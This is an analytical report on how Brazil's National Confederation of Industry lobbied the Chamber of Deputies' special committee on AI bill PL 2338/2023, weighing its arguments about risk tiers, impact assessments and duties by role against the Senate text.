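# Brazil's National Confederation of Industry (CNI) and the AI bill PL 2338/2023 in the Chamber of Deputies, 2025

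## The AI bill, the special committee and CNI

PL 2338/2023 is a bill for a general Brazilian law on artificial intelligence. The Senate passed it on 10 December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of Congress, in March 2025. The Chamber set up a special committee to study it. In August 2025 the National Confederation of Industry (Confederação Nacional da Indústria, CNI) asked the committee to narrow the bill, arguing that it would raise companies' costs and slow the use of AI in factories. As of 1 October 2026, the bill was still pending in the Chamber.

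### What CNI is

CNI is the national employers' body for Brazilian industry. Its members are the industrial federations of the 26 states and the Federal District, which bring together local employers' unions organized by industry. CNI therefore represents both firms that build AI systems and firms that only buy them. The federations also take their own positions. In a study of the Senate text, the Minas Gerais federation called for clear rules that promote innovation without giving up safety or fundamental rights (FIEMG, 2025).

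Besides lobbying, CNI organises and runs SENAI, the national industrial training service, under a decree-law of 1942. SENAI trains factory workers and does applied research for companies, and is funded by a levy on industrial payrolls. CNI can therefore send technical staff as well as lawyers to Congress. Senado Federal's *Pauta da 17ª Reunião* (2024), the agenda for a Senate hearing on AI risk categories on 1 July 2024, listed SENAI's technology director as CNI's representative.

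CNI's influence in Congress rests partly on formal rules. The Chamber's rules of procedure let national employers' and workers' organisations accredit representatives, who may brief committees, party leaders and individual deputies. The Constitution also lets national confederations of employers' or workers' unions challenge a law directly before the Supreme Court, which gives legislators some reason to hear CNI's objections early. CNI also publishes an annual list of the bills it supports and opposes.

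### What the Senate text would do

PL 2338/2023 originated with a commission of jurists that Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, appointed in February 2022. Pacheco filed the bill in May 2023, after the commission had finished its report, and a temporary Senate committee then rewrote it over more than a year. Patrícia Blanco, who chairs Congress's advisory council on the media, recounted this history at a hearing on 3 August 2026 (Senado Federal, *Notas Taquigráficas*, 2026).

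The Senate text sorts AI systems mainly by what people use them for. Article 13 lists the excessive-risk systems, which the bill prohibits. They include autonomous weapons and systems that use subliminal techniques, according to Brasil de Fato (2024), a left-wing outlet critical of the industry's position. Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2025), a coalition of digital-rights groups, reads the list as allowing additions but not removals.

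Article 14 lists the high-risk uses, which Brasil de Fato reported include self-driving vehicles, water and electricity supply, public-service and university entrance exams, policing, health and education. Article 15 sets the criteria for regulators to classify further uses as high-risk. Systems outside both lists face only general rules on data protection and fundamental rights. Brasil de Fato suggested translation tools and customer-service systems as likely examples.

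Article 12 covers the preliminary assessment that would determine which tier a company's AI system falls into. The version before the Senate committee in September 2024 obliged both developers and deployers to assess every AI system, document the result and keep it for five years, as the lawyer Luis Fernando Prado complained at a hearing that month. On 28 November 2024, the Senate's rapporteur, Senator Eduardo Gomes, presented a supplementary report, *Complementação de Voto*, that made the assessment a good practice instead of a legal obligation.

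The bill divides companies into developers, which build an AI system, deployers (*aplicadores*), which use it, and distributors, which pass it on. A factory that buys a camera system to spot faulty parts is a deployer, and the firm that built the system is its developer. Gomes's November version assigned duties according to these roles, so that a deployer would not answer for choices that only a developer can make. The heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, which need an algorithmic impact assessment, a documented study of the harms a system might cause and the measures against them. Extra duties apply to general-purpose AI systems that pose a systemic risk.

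Gomes's version exempted from the law any use of AI by a private individual for non-economic purposes. It also exempted research, testing and development before a system reaches the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions.

The bill gives people affected by AI two sets of rights. Article 5 applies at every level of risk and includes the right to know that one is dealing with an AI system. Article 6 adds the rights to an explanation, to contest a decision and to have it reviewed. An earlier draft extended the Article 6 rights to any system with "relevant legal effects", but Gomes struck out that phrase, leaving them only for high-risk systems.

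To enforce its rules, the bill creates the SIA, a national system for AI regulation and governance that joins a central authority with the existing sector regulators. Vilela reported for the news site BSB Capital that the data protection authority, ANPD, would coordinate the system. Agencies such as Anatel in telecommunications and Anvisa in health would keep the lead in their own fields, and Brasil de Fato described the SIA's role as residual next to theirs.

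The copyright chapter imposes the bill's most direct cost. Sérgio Branco, a director of the Rio de Janeiro technology institute ITS Rio, explained the chapter to the media council at the August 2026 hearing. Article 62 requires AI developers to publish a summary of the protected content they used in training. Article 63 lists the uses that need no payment. Under article 65, anyone who uses protected content to mine data or to train or develop an AI system must pay the rights holders. Branco considered the exceptions in article 63 so narrow that payment would be the general rule.

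### CNI in the Senate, 2024

CNI presented its position to senators on 4 September 2024, at a hearing on self-regulation. Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2024) gives the full testimony of CNI's lawyer, Christina Aires, who stood in for its president, Antonio Ricardo Alvarez Alban. Aires told the committee that AI was already ordinary software in industry, that much of it ran from machine to machine without using personal data, and that Brazil might deindustrialise without it. Aires thought the law should apply only once a product enters the market. Otherwise, as CNI's innovation director had put it, he would have to program with a regulator beside him. Aires also wanted closed lists of high-risk uses, preliminary assessments only in doubtful cases, and sector regulators in charge wherever they had the expertise. Aires argued that a single authority for the whole economy would lack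 the staff and money. CNI instead proposed "regulated self-regulation", in which companies and regulators adjust the rules together as the technology changes.

Several of these requests resemble changes in Gomes's report twelve weeks later, notably the exemption for development before market entry, the optional preliminary assessment and the larger role for sector regulators. This is weak evidence of CNI's influence, because Gomes credited the changes to amendments by named senators, and other witnesses at the September hearing had asked for much the same. Prado wanted a testing exemption and lighter assessments, and Aires remarked that the earlier speakers had raised exactly CNI's concerns. Gomes also rejected two amendments close to CNI's ideas, which would have taken the design, development and adoption of AI out of the law entirely. He saw coverage of every phase as part of a delicate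 balance between rights and innovation. That reasoning is hard to reconcile with the exemption he did grant, and the rejection left CNI with a change to seek in the Chamber.

By one account, CNI was not satisfied with the result. Shortly before the Senate committee was due to vote on 3 December 2024, Brasil de Fato reported that CNI, Google and Meta were resisting the bill. The outlet sympathized with the bill's supporters, so its report is better evidence that CNI had objections than of how hard CNI resisted.

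The committee approved the text on 5 December, two days late, and the full Senate approved it on 10 December. The official record of the bill's passage, Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023), lists four senators who voted against it: Cleitinho, Eduardo Girão, Hamilton Mourão and Magno Malta. The Senate took no roll call, as Congresso em Foco noted, so there is no count of the votes in favour.

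### How the special committee works

A bill in the Chamber normally goes through each standing committee whose subject it touches. When more than three of them would have to judge its merits, the Chamber's president can create a special committee to review it instead. Hugo Motta, the Chamber's president, did this for the AI bill on 4 April 2025. His decision, in Câmara dos Deputados' *Ato da Presidência* (2025), provided for 33 full members and 33 alternates, plus one more of each to rotate among parties that would otherwise have no seat. On 29 April he named the members and called their first meeting for 20 May. Luísa Canziani became chair and Aguinaldo Ribeiro rapporteur.

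The rapporteur, Ribeiro, matters most to a body like CNI because he writes the committee's report, recommends which amendments to accept, and may propose a new text to replace the Senate's. Outside organisations can testify, send in position papers and give deputies finished wording, but only deputies can file amendments. CNI's wording can therefore reach the bill only if a deputy files it as an amendment or Ribeiro writes it into his own text. Either way, it carries a deputy's name, which makes its origin hard to trace.

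The committee's report goes to the full Chamber for a vote. Because the bill started in the Senate, the Chamber is the revising house under article 65 of the Constitution. If deputies change the text, the bill returns to the Senate, which decides whether to accept the changes, including any concessions CNI has won.

### The timetable, and how it slipped

Canziani and Ribeiro's work plan of 27 May 2025, Câmara dos Deputados' *Comissão Especial destinada a proferir parecer ao PL 2338/2023 (Inteligência Artificial)* (2025), aimed to finish within the year. It had four phases:

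1. Ten public hearings from 10 June to 9 September, on subjects that ran from definitions and fundamental rights to competitiveness, copyright and AI in public services. Most panels were to mix government, academia, companies and civil society, though the plan listed no companies for the hearing on the SIA and no civil society groups for the one on public services.
2. Seminars in Brazil's five regions and one international seminar, between September and November. The possible guests included representatives of the European Union, the United States and China.
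3. Ribeiro's report, by 25 November.
4. Debate and a committee vote, in November and December.

CNI testified on 12 August, during the first phase. The later deadlines were missed, and Ribeiro had still not finished his report half a year after the planned vote.

In early June 2026 a vote briefly looked close. On 7 June Sobreira (2026), in *IA, maioridade penal e Banco Central estarão no centro da agenda*, listed AI among the main items for the coming week in Congress. Two days later Motta ruled out a vote. According to Lins (2026), in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, he told reporters that the vote depended on how Ribeiro's report turned out, that the agenda was blocked, and that the Chamber was still talking to the Senate. In Brazil, a blocked agenda means that overdue urgent bills must be voted on before anything else. Waiting for the talks with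 the Senate is sensible, because senators could remove changes they dislike as soon as the bill returns to them for its second reading.

By mid-July the vote had been postponed until after the October general election. Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) criticized the delay for leaving companies in a regulatory vacuum while the Superior Electoral Court was already imposing its own strict demands for 2026. On 3 August Blanco told the media council that everyone was still waiting for Ribeiro's report. Later that month, during the election campaign, PB Agora's *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital* (2026) still named Ribeiro as rapporteur.

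Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026) gave the bill's status on 1 October as under discussion in the Chamber, with 37 other proposals attached. It is unclear whether Ribeiro released a text between then and early December. Bahia Notícias' *Motta adiou a votação de projeto do governo que prevê a regulação* explained that a postponement reported on 17 November concerned another bill, PL 4675/2025, which would place special competition and transparency duties on large technology companies.

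The current Chamber's term ends on 31 January 2027. Under the Chamber's rules, temporary committees end with the term, but bills from the Senate remain pending. If the deputies do not vote on PL 2338/2023 before then, it will go to the newly elected Chamber without its special committee, and Ribeiro's role as the committee's rapporteur will end.

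## How CNI argued that the bill would harm industry

CNI told the special committee that the bill would make AI more expensive, drive away developers and investors, and leave Brazilian factories with outdated technology. Rodrigo Pastl Pontes, an engineer who manages digital transformation at CNI, prepared this case for the hearing of 12 August 2025 in a slide deck, *Considerações Competitividade e Ecossistema* (2025), which gives vivid examples but no numbers.

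### From the Legislative Agenda to the hearing

AI was already among the priorities in CNI's Legislative Agenda for 2025, the 30th edition of its annual list of bills. Congress held a ceremonial joint session on 25 March to launch the list. According to the transcript, Congresso Nacional's *5ª Sessão* (2025), one senator and three deputies had requested the session, including Marcos Pereira, a former industry minister from the Republicanos party, and Benedita da Silva of the governing Workers' Party. Carlos Veras, a Workers' Party deputy and former trade union leader, opened the session and conveyed the Chamber leadership's greetings on behalf of Hugo Motta. Ten days later, Motta created the special committee.

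At the launch, Senator Efraim Filho said such a list was useful because thousands of bills circulate in Congress and legislators would get little done without focus. He also called open contact between producers and legislators extremely necessary. Pereira said he was comfortable taking up the requests of CNI and the state federations. Senator Izalci Lucas complained that industry had no strong parliamentary front (a cross-party caucus), while nothing got through Congress without the agricultural one. The session shows that CNI had supporters in several parties, but it is poor evidence of power over any particular bill, since legislators attend such ceremonies out of courtesy.

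To speak before the special committee, CNI needed a deputy to propose it as a guest. By 28 May deputies had filed 29 requests for hearings, a seminar and extra speakers, and four of these requests named CNI. REQ 1/2025 was for a hearing on how AI regulation would affect competitiveness and innovation. Its other proposed guests were the Brazilian AI association (ABRIA), the Central Bank, the OECD and the export agency ApexBrasil. The other three requests were about the difficulty of complying with the bill (REQ 2), the balance between security and competitiveness (REQ 6) and the private sector's view of regulation (REQ 16).

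It is unclear who wrote REQ 1. Câmara dos Deputados' *Audiência Pública Extraordinária* (2025), the transcript of a hearing on 10 September, lists Adriana Ventura first among several authors of a group of requests that includes REQ 6. Ventura may have written REQ 1 too, because REQ 1 and REQ 6 both deal with competitiveness and propose CNI and the OECD as guests, but that is a guess.

CNI probably did not have to push hard for its invitation. Before the committee first met, its chair, Luísa Canziani, said in an interview with Congresso em Foco that she wanted a more technical and plural debate that would include business (*Câmara quer nova abordagem para projeto de IA do Senado*, 2025).

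### The panel of 12 August

The hearing's subject was "national ecosystem and competitiveness". Abinee's *Informativo Semanal Agenda do Congresso Nacional* (2025), a bulletin from the electrical and electronics industry association, listed six guests in advance:

- Rodrigo Pastl Pontes, for CNI
- Roberta Barreira Sousa Aires, a lawyer at CNC, the national confederation of commerce, services and tourism
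- Ana Paula Bialer, a consultant to Movimento Brasil Competitivo (MBC), a business-backed group that campaigns on competitiveness
- Jean Paul Torres Neumann, for Assespro, which represents information technology companies
- Uallace Moreira Lima, a secretary at the industry ministry, MDIC
- Victor Oliveira Fernandes, a member of the council of the competition authority, CADE

REQ 1 had proposed only CNI from this list. REQ 16 matches the list more closely, since it had named CNI, CNC and Assespro. The committee seems to have taken the subject from REQ 1 and much of the panel from REQ 16. CNI was also invited to a hearing on tax exemptions that was due to start half an hour later that afternoon.

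Four of the six guests spoke for business and two for the government. None came from a university or a civil society group. Deputies had asked to add Iana Chan of the organization Programaria to the guests in REQ 1 (through REQ 21) and two digital-rights specialists to those in REQ 6 (through REQ 25). None of the three was on the list for 12 August, although the committee's work plan had promised mixed panels.

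The speaker counts in *Audiências Públicas da Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados* (Rodrigues, Novoa and Mendonça, 2025) help show whether this was typical of the hearings. They were compiled for Data Privacy Brasil, an organization that teaches and researches data protection. Its team followed the committee from May to September 2025, checked its notes against official minutes from July onward, and sorted the guests into four sectors. The counts cover eleven hearings and exclude the opening meeting, which had no outside guests. The last column below is recalculated from the figures for each hearing.

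| Sector | Panel of 12 August | Published figure, all hearings | Average of the eleven hearings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private | 66.7% | 33.1% | 33.1% |
| Government | 33.3% | 27.7% | 27.7% |
| Civil society | 0% | 21.6% | 21.6% |
| Technical and scientific | 0% | 15% | 17.6% |

The published 15% appears to be an error, because the four published figures add up to 97.4%, while the recalculated ones add up to 100%. The 33.1% is the average of eleven percentages, so a speaker on a panel of five counts for more than a speaker on a panel of eight. The private sector's share is still roughly a third when calculated from estimates of the number of speakers behind each percentage.

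Other limits matter more. Rodrigues and colleagues classified speakers by the body they represented on the day, and they warn that counting other affiliations would change the result. They also chose not to examine whether groups that call themselves civil society are independent of companies, so they may have understated the private share. The results depend heavily on these labels. For example, the 66.7% for 12 August is correct only if they counted MBC as private. Their data may also have a gap, because they list a hearing on 9 September but none on 10 September, the date of the hearing in the Chamber's transcript.

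Business had the largest share of speakers over the whole cycle, though well short of a majority. Of the eleven hearings, the one where CNI spoke on 12 August had the highest share of business speakers and was the only one without academics or civil society. The subject partly explains this mix. Government speakers were the largest group at the hearing on governance, and civil society made up 80% of a panel on copyright. Even so, an economist or a digital-rights lawyer might have asked CNI for evidence, but that was left to the deputies and two government officials.

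### The three pairs of pictures

Pastl Pontes opened the deck with three pairs of pictures:

1. An image from a 2021 paper on detecting drowsy drivers with deep learning, and a Caterpillar mining truck.
2. An image from a car dealer's article on driver-assistance systems, and a driverless vehicle that moves goods around a factory.
3. An image from a Chicago television report about a child who walked into the path of a truck, and a German robot that weeds fields.

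The slides have no captions, only the word "example" and the source of each image. The point of the pictures may be the one Pastl Pontes made on the next slide, that these technologies span sectors and applications and are essential to "neo-industrialization", the government's term for rebuilding Brazilian industry.

CNI probably meant that one technique can be used in products with very different risks. Image recognition might determine whether a truck brakes for a child or which plant a robot pulls out of the ground. A failure in the truck could kill someone, while a failure in the robot would destroy a lettuce. On this reading, it would make little sense for a law to impose the same duties on both just because they use the same technique. This fits the end of the deck, where CNI asks for rules on high-risk uses instead of on the technology itself. The mining truck example is harder to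 fit, because the truck could have the same drowsiness camera as a car or no driver at all.

This is a convincing argument against regulating a technique, but a much weaker one against PL 2338/2023, because the Senate text already sorts systems mainly by use. The pictures would count against the bill only if its high-risk list included harmless factory machines or its general rules were a real burden on them.

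The choice of pictures also favors industry. Mining trucks and factory vehicles can run people over, and the people nearby are employees who cannot easily stay away. A camera that watches a driver for signs of fatigue also collects information that an employer could use for discipline as well as safety. The weeding robot is an easy case for a risk-based law, but the other industrial examples are closer to the difficult cases.

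### From objections to predictions

After the pictures, Pastl Pontes listed eight objections to the bill and added "and much more". Most concern its scope, its definition of high risk, its regulators or its copyright rules. He also objected that new rights for users would lead to lawsuits, and that the burden would fall hardest on startups and small firms. The most unusual objection was that the bill borrows the principles of precaution and prevention from environmental law, which CNI considers unsuitable for AI. The precautionary principle lets authorities act against a serious possible harm before scientists have established whether it is real.

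At least one objection was partly out of date. Pastl Pontes wrote that the bill regulates AI from conception and development through to use, but he did not mention the exemption for work before market entry that Gomes had added in the Senate. The objection is still partly valid because real-world tests are not exempt and the copyright chapter applies to training.

The next slide lists fourteen consequences. Pastl Pontes did not spell out how they connect, but they can be arranged as a chain:

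1. The bill raises companies' costs, and several regulators with competing rules add to the burden.
2. Developers pull back, investment leaves and foreign companies decide not to come.
3. Brazil produces fewer competitive digital products and innovates less.
4. Skilled people emigrate, the remaining workforce lacks skills, and industry becomes outdated and weak.
5. "We will become consumers" (*viraremos consumidores*) of technology made elsewhere.

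On the slide, CNI also warns that the bill would work against three national programs. B+P (Brasil Mais Produtivo) helps smaller companies raise productivity and adopt digital tools. MOVER gives carmakers incentives for cleaner vehicles and for research. NIB (Nova Indústria Brasil) is the federal government's broader industrial policy, whose goals include digitizing industry. CNI has a direct interest in B+P because SENAI is one of the bodies that deliver it.

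### How well the predictions hold up

CNI's slides list fourteen predicted consequences for Brazilian industry as a whole, but give no figure, source or time frame for any of them. Pastl Pontes may have supplied some of these details aloud.

The first step in CNI's argument is the most believable. Impact assessments take staff time, and AI developers would owe copyright payments, so some firms' costs would certainly rise. But it matters how much they would rise and for how many firms. CNI could have used its state federations and SENAI's engineers to examine twenty factories, count the systems that would be high-risk under article 14, and estimate the cost of compliance. That estimate would have been more useful to the committee than all fourteen predictions.

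Each later step needs an extra assumption. For investment to leave, compliance costs would have to be large compared with the other factors investors weigh, such as taxes, interest rates and the size of the Brazilian market. For skilled people to emigrate because of the law, it would have to make jobs in Brazil significantly scarcer or worse. Either could happen, but the slides contain no reason to think that either is likely.

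The final prediction also has a timing problem. Rodrigues and colleagues report that speakers across the hearings already recognized Brazil's dependence on foreign infrastructure, platforms and advanced AI, and that many wanted the country to stop being only a consumer and importer. The bill is not yet in force, so it cannot have caused that dependence, although a bad law could deepen it.

Governments can subsidize a machine and also regulate its safety, as they do when they subsidize cars and require brakes. For the bill to undermine NIB or B+P, compliance would have to cost companies a large part of what those national programs give them. MDIC, the ministry in charge of industrial policy, had a secretary on the same panel, so deputies could have asked him whether he saw a conflict.

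Among Brazilian industrial firms with 100 or more employees, the share using AI rose from 16.9% in 2022 to 41.9% in 2024, while the bill was going through the Senate. IBGE, Brazil's statistics agency, published the 2024 figure in September 2025, a month after the hearing.

This is weak evidence against the idea that the prospect of regulation deters factories from adopting AI. A bill that may change or fail deters companies less than a law enforced with inspections and fines, and AI tools improved so much in those two years that adoption would probably have risen sharply under almost any policy. The survey also leaves out firms with fewer than 100 employees, and CNI claims that small companies would suffer most.

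In the same survey, the obstacles to adopting advanced digital technology that firms most often named were its high cost and a shortage of qualified staff. This gives CNI's argument some support, because if price is already the main obstacle, a law that adds to it will hurt. But the answers also suggest that cheaper equipment and better training, which CNI is well placed to help with, would do more for factories than a narrower bill.

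### The case that clear rules attract investment

Supporters of regulation predict the opposite. Rodrigues and colleagues argue that clear rules increase public trust and reduce legal uncertainty, which encourages investment and research. A company that doesn't know what the law demands can't plan for it, so it may hold back, or may invest and later lose in court. They add that there is no sign that well-designed, democratically made regulation harms innovation.

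Rodrigues and colleagues offer no more data than CNI does. They chose not to use academic literature, and they present this view partly as a lesson of the hearings. But they report that some speakers expected the bill to add costs and keep new developers out of the market, and that Congress had reached no consensus. Data Privacy Brasil is also an interested party, since it campaigns for data protection and REQ 18 proposed one of its representatives as a speaker. Rodrigues and colleagues say, however, that their report does not express the group's institutional position.

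The two sides are closer than their predictions make them seem. CNI did not ask the committee to drop the bill. Pastl Pontes proposed a narrower law and also called for legal certainty. Both sides accept that companies invest more readily when they understand the rules, but they disagree about whether the Senate text provides such rules. CNI says it does not, because the high-risk definitions are too generic and companies would face lawsuits from users as well as action by regulators. CNI would have done better to lead with this argument than with the forecast of national decline, because anyone can check it against the wording of particular articles.

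Delay harms companies under either theory, because they cannot plan around a law whose final text is unknown. Members of the special committee raised concerns about delay soon after the hearings ended, saying in Correio Braziliense's *País segue na retaguarda da IA* (1 October 2025) that Brazil was behind other countries and needed to regulate AI faster. One reason they gave was that, by the time the bill reached the Chamber, generative AI had completely changed the picture legislators had when the discussions began. This partly supports CNI's case for rewriting the bill.

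## The request to regulate only high-risk uses

CNI asked the special committee to limit the law to high-risk and excessive-risk uses of AI. The Senate text already reserves its heaviest duties for high-risk systems, so it mostly met CNI's request on several points. The biggest practical difference is that CNI would exempt lower-risk systems from a short list of rights and duties that the Senate text applies to all AI systems.

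### Slides, drafted wording and amendments

CNI's requests in *Considerações Competitividade e Ecossistema* are short bullet points. Pastl Pontes did not cite any article of the bill or draft new text, so matching a request to an article takes some interpretation.

Two other industry speakers were more specific at the hearing of 16 September 2025. Marcos Ferrari, who heads the telecoms association Conexis Brasil Digital, proposed new wording for five articles in his slides, *Ponderações quanto aos Impactos no Setor de Telecomunicações* (2025). Jonathan Goudinho of IBM named the articles he objected to and described how he would fix them, according to *Informação Técnica* (Carneiro and Fernandes, 2025), a summary of the hearing by two of the Chamber's legislative consultants.

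None of these requests was an amendment, and it is unclear whether any deputy later filed one based on what CNI, Conexis or IBM wanted.

The articles discussed here come from the text that Gomes presented to the Senate committee in December 2024. The Senate recorded a revised version on 19 December, but the changes seem small. Two papers that argue for a stricter law quote parts of the Chamber's version, and those parts match Gomes's text almost word for word. The papers are Coalizão Direitos na Rede's *Pílulas de Conhecimento sobre IA* (2025) and Data Privacy Brasil's *Contribuições à Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados* (2025).

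### Excluding low-risk systems

CNI wanted Article 1, which sets the scope of the law, to exclude low- and medium-risk systems and systems that do not interact with people. The bill has no medium-risk class. It puts every system that is neither prohibited nor high-risk into a single group, and CNI would exempt that whole group.

The Minas Gerais industry federation, a CNI member, told companies in FIEMG's *Privacidade em Pauta* that low-risk systems carry few obligations. Apart from copyright, the main rules that cover them are:

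- **Article 5:** people have a right to know that they are interacting with AI, to privacy, and to the correction of unlawful bias.
- **Article 17:** companies must keep their systems safe and respect the rights of those affected.
- **Article 19:** systems that generate synthetic content must mark it as such.
- **Article 37:** in a lawsuit, the judge must shift the burden of proof to the company if the victim is in a weak position or the system's workings make proof too hard.
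- **Article 42:** companies must report serious security incidents.

The list is short, but CNI has some reason to care about it because a breach can cost a company up to R$50 million or 2% of its gross revenue in Brazil.

CNI has a fair point about machines that interact only with other machines, but an exemption would change little for them. The right to information in article 5 concerns people's interactions with AI, so it gives people little to claim over a program that adjusts the temperature of a furnace. Interaction is also a poor test of risk. Article 14 lists as high-risk both software that ranks job applicants, which may never interact with them, and an AI safety device on a water network, which has no contact with the households that depend on it.

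The best objection to CNI's request is that someone has to check which systems are low-risk. Under article 12, a company may assess its own system, and the authority can reclassify it. If the law did not cover low-risk systems at all, a company that wrongly rated its system low-risk could argue that the regulator had no power to ask about it.

Coalizão Direitos na Rede therefore wanted to make the assessment compulsory, and argued that this would not hold back innovation because work before market entry was exempt. On 16 September, Renan Gaya, a director in the federal government's digital secretariat, also asked for a compulsory assessment, with a simplified official method ready within two years. CNI could answer the objection by keeping the classification rules for everyone and dropping the other duties, but Pastl Pontes did not propose that.

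Conexis drafted an exemption that would serve factories well. Ferrari proposed exempting AI that runs only on a company's "operational data", which he defined as information related to operations and confined to internal systems. His examples included predictive maintenance and assembly lines. The definition is too broad, because a record of how fast each worker packs boxes is also internal information about operations. An employer could use AI to decide from such records whom to dismiss, which is a high-risk use under article 14, and still claim the exemption.

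### Defining high risk

Article 14 lists twelve high-risk uses. Article 15 gives eleven criteria for adding more, and article 16 requires sector regulators to draw up precise lists of what is and is not high-risk. CNI complained that the definitions were generic and left companies unsure how regulators would classify their products. Pastl Pontes offered no better definition, although CNI had asked the Senate for closed lists a year earlier.

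The complaint is stronger against article 15 than against article 14. Several uses in article 14 count as high-risk only if they pose a relevant risk to people, and none counts if the AI has no influence on the result. Article 15 lets regulators add a new use if it meets just one of eleven criteria, and one of these is the "degree of reversibility of the harm". Every harm has some degree of reversibility, so this criterion, read literally, fits any system. Regulators must also consider how likely and how serious the harm is, but the article sets no threshold for either.

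Goudinho made this argument better than CNI did. He singled out "harmful potential" and "reversibility" as elastic terms and suggested scales of severity or probability like those companies use in risk management. He also wanted regulators to consider the context of use and how far a company can reduce the risk. Ribeiro, the rapporteur, agreed that the definitions should be more precise. Carneiro and Fernandes also report that he wanted to rename "excessive risk" as "unacceptable risk".

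Gomes had already rejected a closed list in the Senate. He argued that it would freeze the law and give an unfair advantage to companies whose dangerous uses legislators had failed to foresee, which could hurt Brazilian industry. This is a good argument against closed lists but not against Goudinho's proposal, because regulators can keep the power to add uses and still be required to show that a risk passes a stated threshold.

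More precise wording can also exclude too much. Article 14 covers AI safety devices in "critical infrastructure, such as" traffic control, water and electricity. Conexis wanted to delete the general term and keep only the three examples, because it did not think AI that manages telecoms networks should be classified as high-risk. That change would also exclude gas pipelines and every other kind of critical infrastructure. Ferrari told the committee that AI can redirect network traffic when demand is high, for example during surgery, and that this does not affect fundamental rights. But if surgeons depend on the connection, a failure could injure the patient.

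### Governance duties and impact assessments

CNI wanted governance duties to apply only to high-risk systems. Most of these duties are in article 18, which already applies only to such systems, as does the impact assessment requirement in article 25.

The main exception is generative and general-purpose AI, a specific target that CNI missed. Gomes rejected four amendments that would have limited the duties on such AI to high-risk systems, arguing that the text applied them only to systems with systemic risk. That is true of article 30, but article 29 makes developers of general-purpose and generative systems carry out a preliminary assessment, and article 31 makes developers of any commercial generative system identify and reduce foreseeable risks. A firm that sells a tool for writing product descriptions would have to do both.

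CNI also asked the committee to "reduce requirements such as" the impact assessment but didn't specify which parts to cut. The assessment must cover risks and benefits to fundamental rights, the measures against the risks, and their effectiveness. Companies must complete it before the system reaches the market, update it periodically and publish the conclusions, except for trade secrets. They can combine it with the impact report that data protection law may already require, and sector regulators can relax it. Gomes considered these rules flexible enough and rejected four amendments on the subject.

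Ferrari, of Conexis, proposed replacing periodic updates with a new assessment on request, when a change in the system or its use creates a concrete risk to fundamental rights. Companies would not have to repeat paperwork for a system that has not changed. But somebody would have to notice the new risk before requesting an assessment, and periodic updates are one way to notice it.

Data Privacy Brasil proposed adding to the assessment four compulsory stages (preparation, identifying risks, reducing them and monitoring) and a right for affected groups to take part. It argued that if each sector regulator has to write its own method first, enforcement will start late and at different times for different companies. It also warned that a company acting in good faith could be penalized for choosing the wrong method.

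That last argument should interest CNI, which complains of legal uncertainty. A fixed method would mean more work for some companies, but they would know when they had done enough. Requiring participation for every high-risk system is harder to justify, because finding and consulting representatives could take a small firm longer than the technical analysis.

### Dividing duties by role

CNI asked for duties that match each company's role in the supply chain. Article 18 already gives developers and deployers separate duties. Developers must test the system, log its operation and give deployers the information they need. Deployers must monitor accuracy and document tests and human supervision. A deployer that substantially modifies a system, or changes its purpose, takes on the developer's duties.

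The bill is less clear about who must do the impact assessment. Article 25 assigns it to the "developer or deployer" that puts the system on the market, according to its role. Goudinho gave the example of a company that offers a large language model to other firms through a programming interface. One customer may use it in a shop and another to diagnose patients. Only the second use is high-risk, and the model's developer may not know about it. He wanted the deployer to assess the final use and the developer to give the deployer what it needs to do so. Ribeiro agreed that the bill should define the actors and their responsibilities more clearly.

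IBM's proposal makes sense for risks that arise from how a model is used, but many deployers cannot examine the model. Article 25 lets them ask other companies in the chain for information, subject to trade secrets, but a small manufacturer has little leverage over a company like IBM. A fairer rule would make the developer assess the model's general weaknesses and the deployer assess how it uses the model.

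Any duty taken off developers has to fall on someone else, which in industry will often be a factory. CNI represents both developers and factories, which may explain why Pastl Pontes asked only for a "balanced" distribution of duties.

### A driverless vehicle inside a factory

The driverless factory vehicle in CNI's slides might not count as AI if it only follows a fixed line on the floor, because article 4 defines an AI system as one that infers from data how to produce its results. It probably would count if it used cameras to recognize obstacles and choose a route.

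Even then, the Senate text would probably not class it as high-risk. Article 14 covers autonomous vehicles only "in public spaces", and then only if they could pose a relevant risk to people's physical safety. The answer could change in three situations:

- The vehicle crosses a public road between two buildings.
- The factory uses the vehicle's data to evaluate workers, which makes that use high-risk.
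- Regulators add factory vehicles to the list under article 15, for example because they pose significant risks to health. They would first have to consult the public and analyse the rule's impact.

| | Senate text, not high-risk | Senate text, high-risk | CNI's proposal, not high-risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker | Keep the vehicle safe; report serious incidents | Also test it, log its operation, inform the factory and assess its impact | No duties under the AI law |
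| Factory | Keep its use safe; report serious incidents | Also monitor accuracy and document tests and human supervision | No duties under the AI law |
| Workers nearby | Right to know that they are interacting with AI; easier proof in court | Also explanation and human review of the system's decisions | Protection from other laws only |

The table is based on the assumption that the maker carries out the impact assessment, since it puts the vehicle on the market. The factory might also have to do one if it adapted the vehicle to a new purpose.

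Most of the duties CNI complained about therefore do not apply to its own example. Under CNI's proposal, labour, civil and data protection law would still apply, as would Brazil's workplace rules on machine safety. The maker and the factory would save the cost of notifying workers and reporting serious incidents. An injured worker could lose the help with proof that article 37 provides, which may matter a lot when the cause of the accident lies inside a trained model.

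The public-space test is a strange way to measure danger, since a heavy vehicle can crush someone inside a factory as well as outside it. The test is defensible only if workplace safety rules cover AI errors as well as brakes and machine guards. CNI could have helped the committee by showing that the rules cover AI errors.

### Ready-made software, regulated products and small firms

CNI wanted lighter rules for off-the-shelf software and for AI built into already regulated products. The Senate text has no special rules for either, although sector regulators can relax or waive duties according to a company's place in the supply chain.

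The case for exempting off-the-shelf software is weak, because how a company buys a program does not determine what harm it can do. Thousands of employers could buy the same recruitment tool, and any bias in it would affect applicants to all of them.

The argument is stronger for regulated products. Article 21 requires high-risk systems to comply with both the AI law and the rules of their own sector, so the maker of a medical device could have to prove the same thing twice. Older product rules, however, may not require tests of how a trained model behaves in unfamiliar conditions. A narrow exemption could address this by letting makers rely on an existing test where it covers the same risk. Pastl Pontes asked only for "flexibility", which could mean anything from one shared form to a full exemption.

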